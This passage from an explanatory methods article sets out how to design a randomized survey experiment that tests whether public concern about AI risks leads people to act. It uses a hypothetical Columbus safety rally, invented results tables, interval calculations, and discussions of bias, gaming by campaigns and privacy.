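Researchers should first choose the act they want to predict, such as attending a hypothetical rally for mandatory safety tests on advanced AI, outside the Ohio Statehouse in Columbus at noon on Saturday, March 6, 2027. They should publish their planned analysis in advance, along with a definition of attendance, such as staying for 20 minutes. Otherwise, if hardly anyone comes, they might be tempted to treat registration as the main result.

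Next they need a probability sample, in which everyone in the area has a known chance of selection. They could get one by writing to randomly chosen addresses within an hour's drive of Columbus. Many AI polls use a cheaper method. The AI Policy Institute, for example, found likely voters through online panels that people had chosen to join, then weighted their answers to match the electorate on traits such as age and education. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young people, but not for an excess of people who like saying yes to requests, because no census records that trait. This may matter little in a poll about opinions, but it could ruin a study of who acts.

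The study invitation shouldn't mention AI, since people who worry about AI would be more likely to reply. When Cantoni and colleagues emailed every undergraduate at a Hong Kong university, they said the study was about attitudes and preferences and didn't mention politics.

The researchers should also leave a random group of participants uninvited to the rally. If they recruit 3,000 adults, they might invite 2,000 and say nothing about it to the other 1,000. Some of the uninvited group may come without being asked, so the effect of the invitation is the difference between the two groups' attendance rates.

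### The first interview

The interviewer should first ask an open question about the country's most important problem, then have people choose their top three problems from a list. The interviewer should bring up AI only after that. People should separately rate their concern about loss of control, harm to jobs and children, misuse, and local data centers, with a "no opinion" option, and say how much each matters to them personally.

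The interviewer shouldn't explain the risks before asking about them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. An explanation would probably most affect people without a settled view, making them look more concerned than they were before it.

Respondents next face a trade-off whose size is assigned at random. Some could hear that safety tests would delay new medical uses of AI by three months, and others that the delay would be one year or five years. If support falls from 80% at three months to 30% at five years, much of it depends on the delay being short. A question about banning a data center would need a different trade-off, such as lost tax revenue per household, so the results wouldn't directly show which harm people care about more.

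To measure intention, the interviewer should name the rally, the place and the date. Cantoni and colleagues asked, "Are you planning to participate in the July 1st march in 2016?" Students could answer yes, no, or "not sure yet" but leaning toward yes or no. The researchers counted both yes and leaning yes as planning to go. A study of AI concern should report those two groups separately, because people who say a firm yes will probably attend at a higher rate. It should also ask whether people work that Saturday and how they would get to Columbus.

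### A real request at a random price

At the end of the interview, the 2,000 people in the invited group can register for the rally on the organizers' own form. The request needs to be real. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asked people whether they would sign a petition, then write a short statement, then give up part of a bonus ($3 in the United States). This sequence is useful because each request is more demanding than the last. But the donation was only a pretense, and people who discover this have less reason to take the next researcher's request seriously.

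A single rally can't show how participation falls as an act takes more time, so the study needs another act whose length the researchers can vary. They could offer to deliver a letter to each person's state legislator about the AI harm that worries that person most. To send it, people would have to fill in an unpaid form that takes 2, 8 or 32 minutes, chosen at random, and the researchers would tell them the length at the start. Since the letter is the same for every form length, any difference in how many people send it must come from the time required or from chance. The researchers can use the longer forms to ask questions they want answered anyway.

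Here are some invented results for two groups of respondents.

| Time needed to send the letter | Sent it, among people most worried about loss of control | Sent it, among people most worried about data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 40% |
| 8 minutes | 23% | 32% |
| 32 minutes | 8% | 25% |

A study that offered only the two-minute form would conclude that loss of control mobilizes more people. At half an hour, data centers are well ahead. The researchers can summarize each column with a simple model, in which *p* is the share of people who send the letter:

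ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × ln(minutes)

The number *a* reflects how many people act when it takes almost no time, and *b* reflects how quickly they drop out as it takes longer. In the table, *b* is about 0.88 for loss of control and 0.25 for data centers. A high *b* can indicate shallow concern, but it can also occur when people have little free time. If the people worried about data centers are mostly retired, their lower *b* may reflect more free time rather than deeper concern. The researchers chose the length of each person's form at random, but not what each person worries about, so they should compare people of similar age and working hours.

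Researchers can also vary the cost of attending the rally by offering a random half of the invited group a free bus. Bursztyn and colleagues offered some Hong Kong students HK$350, about $45, to spend five minutes of a protest march collecting information about crowd size. The offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points from a base of between 1% and 2%, so nearly nine in ten students who received it still stayed away. Other students could earn the same amount for a similar task at a metro station. Their political views and protest attendance were much like those of students who received no offer, which suggests that the money alone didn't change either.

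The offer still affected attendance a year later, but mainly among students who shared a course and year with many others who had received it. Researchers who invite strangers scattered across a city might therefore underestimate what an organizer could achieve in one church or workplace. To check, they could invite everyone on some randomly chosen streets and only one household on others.

### After the rally

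The researchers should give each invited person a one-time code to scan at their table at the rally. About two weeks later, they should interview everyone again, repeating the questions about concern and asking whether each person attended and, if not, what stopped them. They should pay everyone the same for this interview, since paying only attendees would give people a financial reason to attend.

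The codes matter because people may misreport what they did. Cantoni and colleagues relied on students' own reports, but they had also checked whether students would answer sensitive questions honestly. They gave some students a list of statements and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones. Others saw the list without one sensitive statement, and the difference between the two average counts gave an estimate of the share of students who agreed with that statement. Direct questions produced similar results for three of four sensitive opinions. The exception was support for political violence, which 22% admitted to when asked directly, compared with an estimate of about 39% from the lists.

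People asked about a lawful rally in Ohio are more likely to exaggerate their involvement than to hide it out of fear. *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?* (Jackman and Spahn, 2018) examined a 2012 survey that had overstated turnout by at least 13 percentage points, and attributed 6 of those points to people who said they had voted when they hadn't. If respondents' town votes on a data center, the researchers can ask them for permission to look up whether they voted.

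### A worked example

Suppose the 2,000 invited adults in Columbus give the following results. For simplicity, everyone who reaches a step has passed all the earlier ones.

| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about losing control of AI | 1,400 | 70% | 70% |
| Put AI in their top three issues | 500 | 36% | 25% |
| Say they will attend the rally | 240 | 48% | 12% |
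| Register | 60 | 25% | 3% |
| Attend | 15 | 25% | 0.75% |

Of the 240 people who said they would attend, 15 did. This 6.25% conversion rate from intention to action is much lower than the 40% in the Dutch missile protest. The 15 who attended were 0.75% of all 2,000 adults.

Both figures are uncertain because 15 is a small number. The usual shortcut for a margin of error works poorly for rare events, so it is better to use the Wilson interval. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, its two ends are

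(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.0075 and *n* = 2,000, the interval runs from about 0.46% to 1.23%. For the 6.25%, it runs from about 4% to 10%.

If 1.5 million adults live within an hour's drive of Columbus, 0.75% of them is about 11,000 people, with an interval of about 7,000 to 18,000. This estimates how many would come if someone invited all 1.5 million as carefully as the researchers invited their sample. An organizer who can reach only 3% of those adults should expect about 340 people.

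The 15 attendees are also a minimum count of people with mobilizable concern, because a Saturday rally an hour away is hard for many people to attend. The researchers could next invite the other 1,385 concerned people to a weekday evening meeting near their homes. If 45 come, 60 people will have acted on their concern, which is four times as many as the rally alone revealed but still only about 4% of those who told the interviewer they were concerned.

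### Rules for sorting people

The researchers can now sort all 2,000 people, using rules that they published before the first interview.

| Group | Rule | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizable concern | Came to the rally or to the meeting near home | 60 |
| Shallow concern | Came to neither, and failed at least two of the three tests below | 800 |
| Undetermined | Concerned, but fits neither rule above | 540 |
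| No stated concern | Did not report concern in the first interview | 600 |

A person fails the trade-off test if they drop their support for safety tests at the price they heard, the delay test if they no longer report concern at the second interview, and the request test if they turn down the meeting near home despite being free that evening. By definition, concern that fails any one of these tests is shallow, but the rule requires two failures because a single answer can be a slip or a misunderstanding. People who heard a higher price are more likely to fail the trade-off test, so the researchers should check how much the number of people counted as having shallow concern differs between prices.

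Without the undetermined group, the researchers would have to classify 540 people's concern as shallow on weak evidence. The group includes people who worked both days, people who couldn't be reached for the second interview, and people who care about AI but think rallies are useless. The researchers could classify some of them by later asking for something different, such as a letter or a donation.

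These labels apply to one harm at a time. Dana, the invented Ohio respondent, might ignore a rally about losing control of AI but spend an evening at a council meeting about a data center, so she would belong in a different group for each harm.

An organizer can't put every new contact through two interviews and a rally, and will want a few questions that predict who is likely to come. One simple method is to give a person a point for each of these:

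- bringing up AI in answer to the open question
- putting AI in their top three issues
- rating it extremely important to them personally
- having protested or written to a legislator about any subject
- being able to say how they would travel to the rally

Trippenbach and colleagues grouped people by their views, but people who think alike may not be equally likely to act. Researchers have to check a score meant to predict attendance against who actually attends.

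### Testing the rules on new people

A rule for predicting who attends a rally will nearly always look accurate when tested on the data used to create it. If the researchers compare attendees with everyone else on 40 questions unrelated to attendance, about two will seem to predict it by chance at the usual 5% standard. With only 15 attendees, the rule could easily include a coincidence, such as nine of them owning dogs. The researchers should therefore finalize the rule using the Columbus data and test it, unchanged, on a rally in another city.

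Suppose they interview and invite 2,000 adults in Pittsburgh, and 20 attend.

| Whom the rule picks out | People picked | Attendees among them | Share of those picked who attended | Share of all attendees found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 700 | 16 | 2.3% | 80% |
| Say they will attend | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | 70% |
| Score four or five points | 100 | 12 | 12% | 60% |

An organizer with time for 100 phone calls is better off using the score. Someone with a free email list could write to all 700 very concerned people and reach four more of the eventual attendees than the calls would. Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare the rules, because a prediction that nobody will attend would be right for 99% of the sample.

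The researchers should also compare attendance rates between the cities. If people with at least four points attended at 30% in Columbus and 12% in Pittsburgh, part of the rule's success in Columbus was probably luck. The gap could also come from worse weather or a duller list of speakers in Pittsburgh, so a third city would help. Even a rule that works in all three cities may stop working after a serious AI accident, when people who had never thought about protesting start to consider it.

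### Ways the study could go wrong

#### Unusually willing people

Even in a random sample, people who agree to take part may be unusually willing to do things when asked. Only 19.1% of the students Cantoni and colleagues emailed completed the first survey. Jackman and Spahn attributed 4 points of the overstated turnout in 2012 to differences between people who took part and people who didn't.

In the Columbus example, suppose that only 20% of the people contacted took part, and that the others would have attended the rally at a third of the participants' rate. The true share would be 0.2 × 0.75% + 0.8 × 0.25%, or 0.35%. This is below the 95% interval, which accounts only for random variation. To estimate the bias from people declining to take part, the researchers could send the rally invitation on its own to a random sample of those who refused the interview and count how many come.

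People can also drop out between interviews. Of the 1,576 students raised in Hong Kong who completed the first survey, 1,234 completed all three. If students who marched were more willing to answer the last survey, the published attendance rate is too high. Scanning codes at a rally avoids this problem, because researchers don't need a follow-up interview to know who came.

#### Interviews that prompt people to act

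Asking someone questions about AI for an hour may itself lead them to attend a rally. Psychologists have studied whether questions change behavior, mainly in health and voting, and better studies tend to find smaller effects. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an average of 0.06 across 43 randomized trials. In the six trials with plans published in advance, the average was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

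By a rough conversion, an effect of 0.06 would raise attendance from 15 people to about 17, and an effect of 0.24 would raise it to 23. The evidence on voting is mixed. Mann (2005), in *Unintentional Voter Mobilization*, found no significant effect of pre-election surveys on turnout in three large experiments. But Jackman and Spahn estimated that the 2012 survey, which interviewed people face to face, raised turnout among its respondents by 3 points.

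*Research participation effects*, a review of how studies influence the people in them, notes that simply measuring people can bias later measurements of them. The standard remedy is to skip the earlier measurement for some people. In Columbus, another 1,000 randomly chosen adults could receive the rally invitation without the interview. If 3% of them register, as in the main group, the interview probably had little effect. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 1.3 percentage points, so the researchers would detect only a fairly large effect.

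The wording of the request needs care for the same reason. The conversations Hackenburg and colleagues tested lasted seven minutes on average and raised petition signing by more than ten points. An enthusiastic interviewer could have a similar effect, so everyone invited should hear the same short, neutral description of the rally.

#### Too few attendees

Detecting changes in rare acts requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a free bus doubles rally attendance from 0.75% to 1.5%, the researchers would need about 3,100 people with the offer and 3,100 without it. To detect a rise in letter writing from 5% to 10%, they would need only about 430 in each group. So it makes sense to run the cost experiment on letters and use the rally to check whether people who write letters are also more likely to attend.

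Researchers can also save money by focusing the second round of interviews on likely attendees. They could interview all 240 people who said they would come and a random quarter of the other 1,760, then count each person in that quarter four times. Leaving out the others would be a mistake, since people who never planned to act can make up a large share of those who do.

#### Campaigns that game the measure

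If donors begin to reward groups for a high conversion rate, groups will find ways to raise it. A group that gets 15 attendees from 60 registrations has a rate of 25%. It could take down its public form, register only its 20 most reliable members, get the same 15 people, and report 75%. Donors should look at the number of attendees and the number of people invited as well as the conversion rate.

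A campaign could also try to influence the study, for instance by urging its supporters to join the sample or use someone else's code. Researchers can prevent most of this by choosing the participants themselves, keeping their names from the organizers until they register, and staffing the table at the rally. Companies that oppose regulation have the opposite incentive and might prefer to fund a study of a rally that is inconvenient to attend, such as one in February. Researchers can make both forms of manipulation harder by choosing several events in advance and publishing the results for all of them.

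#### Privacy

By the end of the study, the researchers would have a record of people's political worries and of who went to a protest. An employer could use this record against an engineer at an AI company, and a government could use it against an immigrant. The researchers should ask for separate consent to each check, so that someone can agree to scan a code but refuse a search of voting records. They should store names apart from answers and destroy the file that links them after the last interview. They should avoid photographing faces.

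People who refuse the checks may differ from those who accept. If 80% agree to scan a code, the researchers should compare and report the stated intentions of both groups. Pressing the other 20% to agree would be wrong, and would probably drive the most cautious people out of the study.

### A version for a small group

A local group with 600 email subscribers and no research budget can run the most useful part of this study. It can invite 300 subscribers, chosen at random, to a Saturday rally in the nearest city and the other 300 to a 45-minute meeting in town on a weekday evening. Both invitations should come from the same person, describe the same demand and go out the same number of days before the event. Volunteers can record who comes on a sign-in sheet.

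Suppose 9 people (3%) attend the rally and 30 (10%) attend the meeting. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group has learned that most subscribers who would attend an event in town won't travel to the city for one. The group could then phone 20 randomly chosen people who missed the rally, ask what stopped them, and invite them to the next meeting in town.

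Before describing the group's position, the registration form should ask people which AI harm worries them most. Over several events, the group could see whether people worried about jobs attend as often as people worried about losing control of AI. A dozen people in each category would be too few for reliable percentages, but enough to show whether the group had misjudged why its members join.

Subscribers have already shown some interest, so none of this reveals much about the public. To learn about the public, volunteers could choose 100 random addresses within a mile of the venue, knock on each door until someone answers, ask what the country's biggest problem is, and then invite the person to the meeting. If all 100 people hear the invitation and none comes, the group can be fairly confident that the same invitation would bring fewer than 3% of the neighbors.
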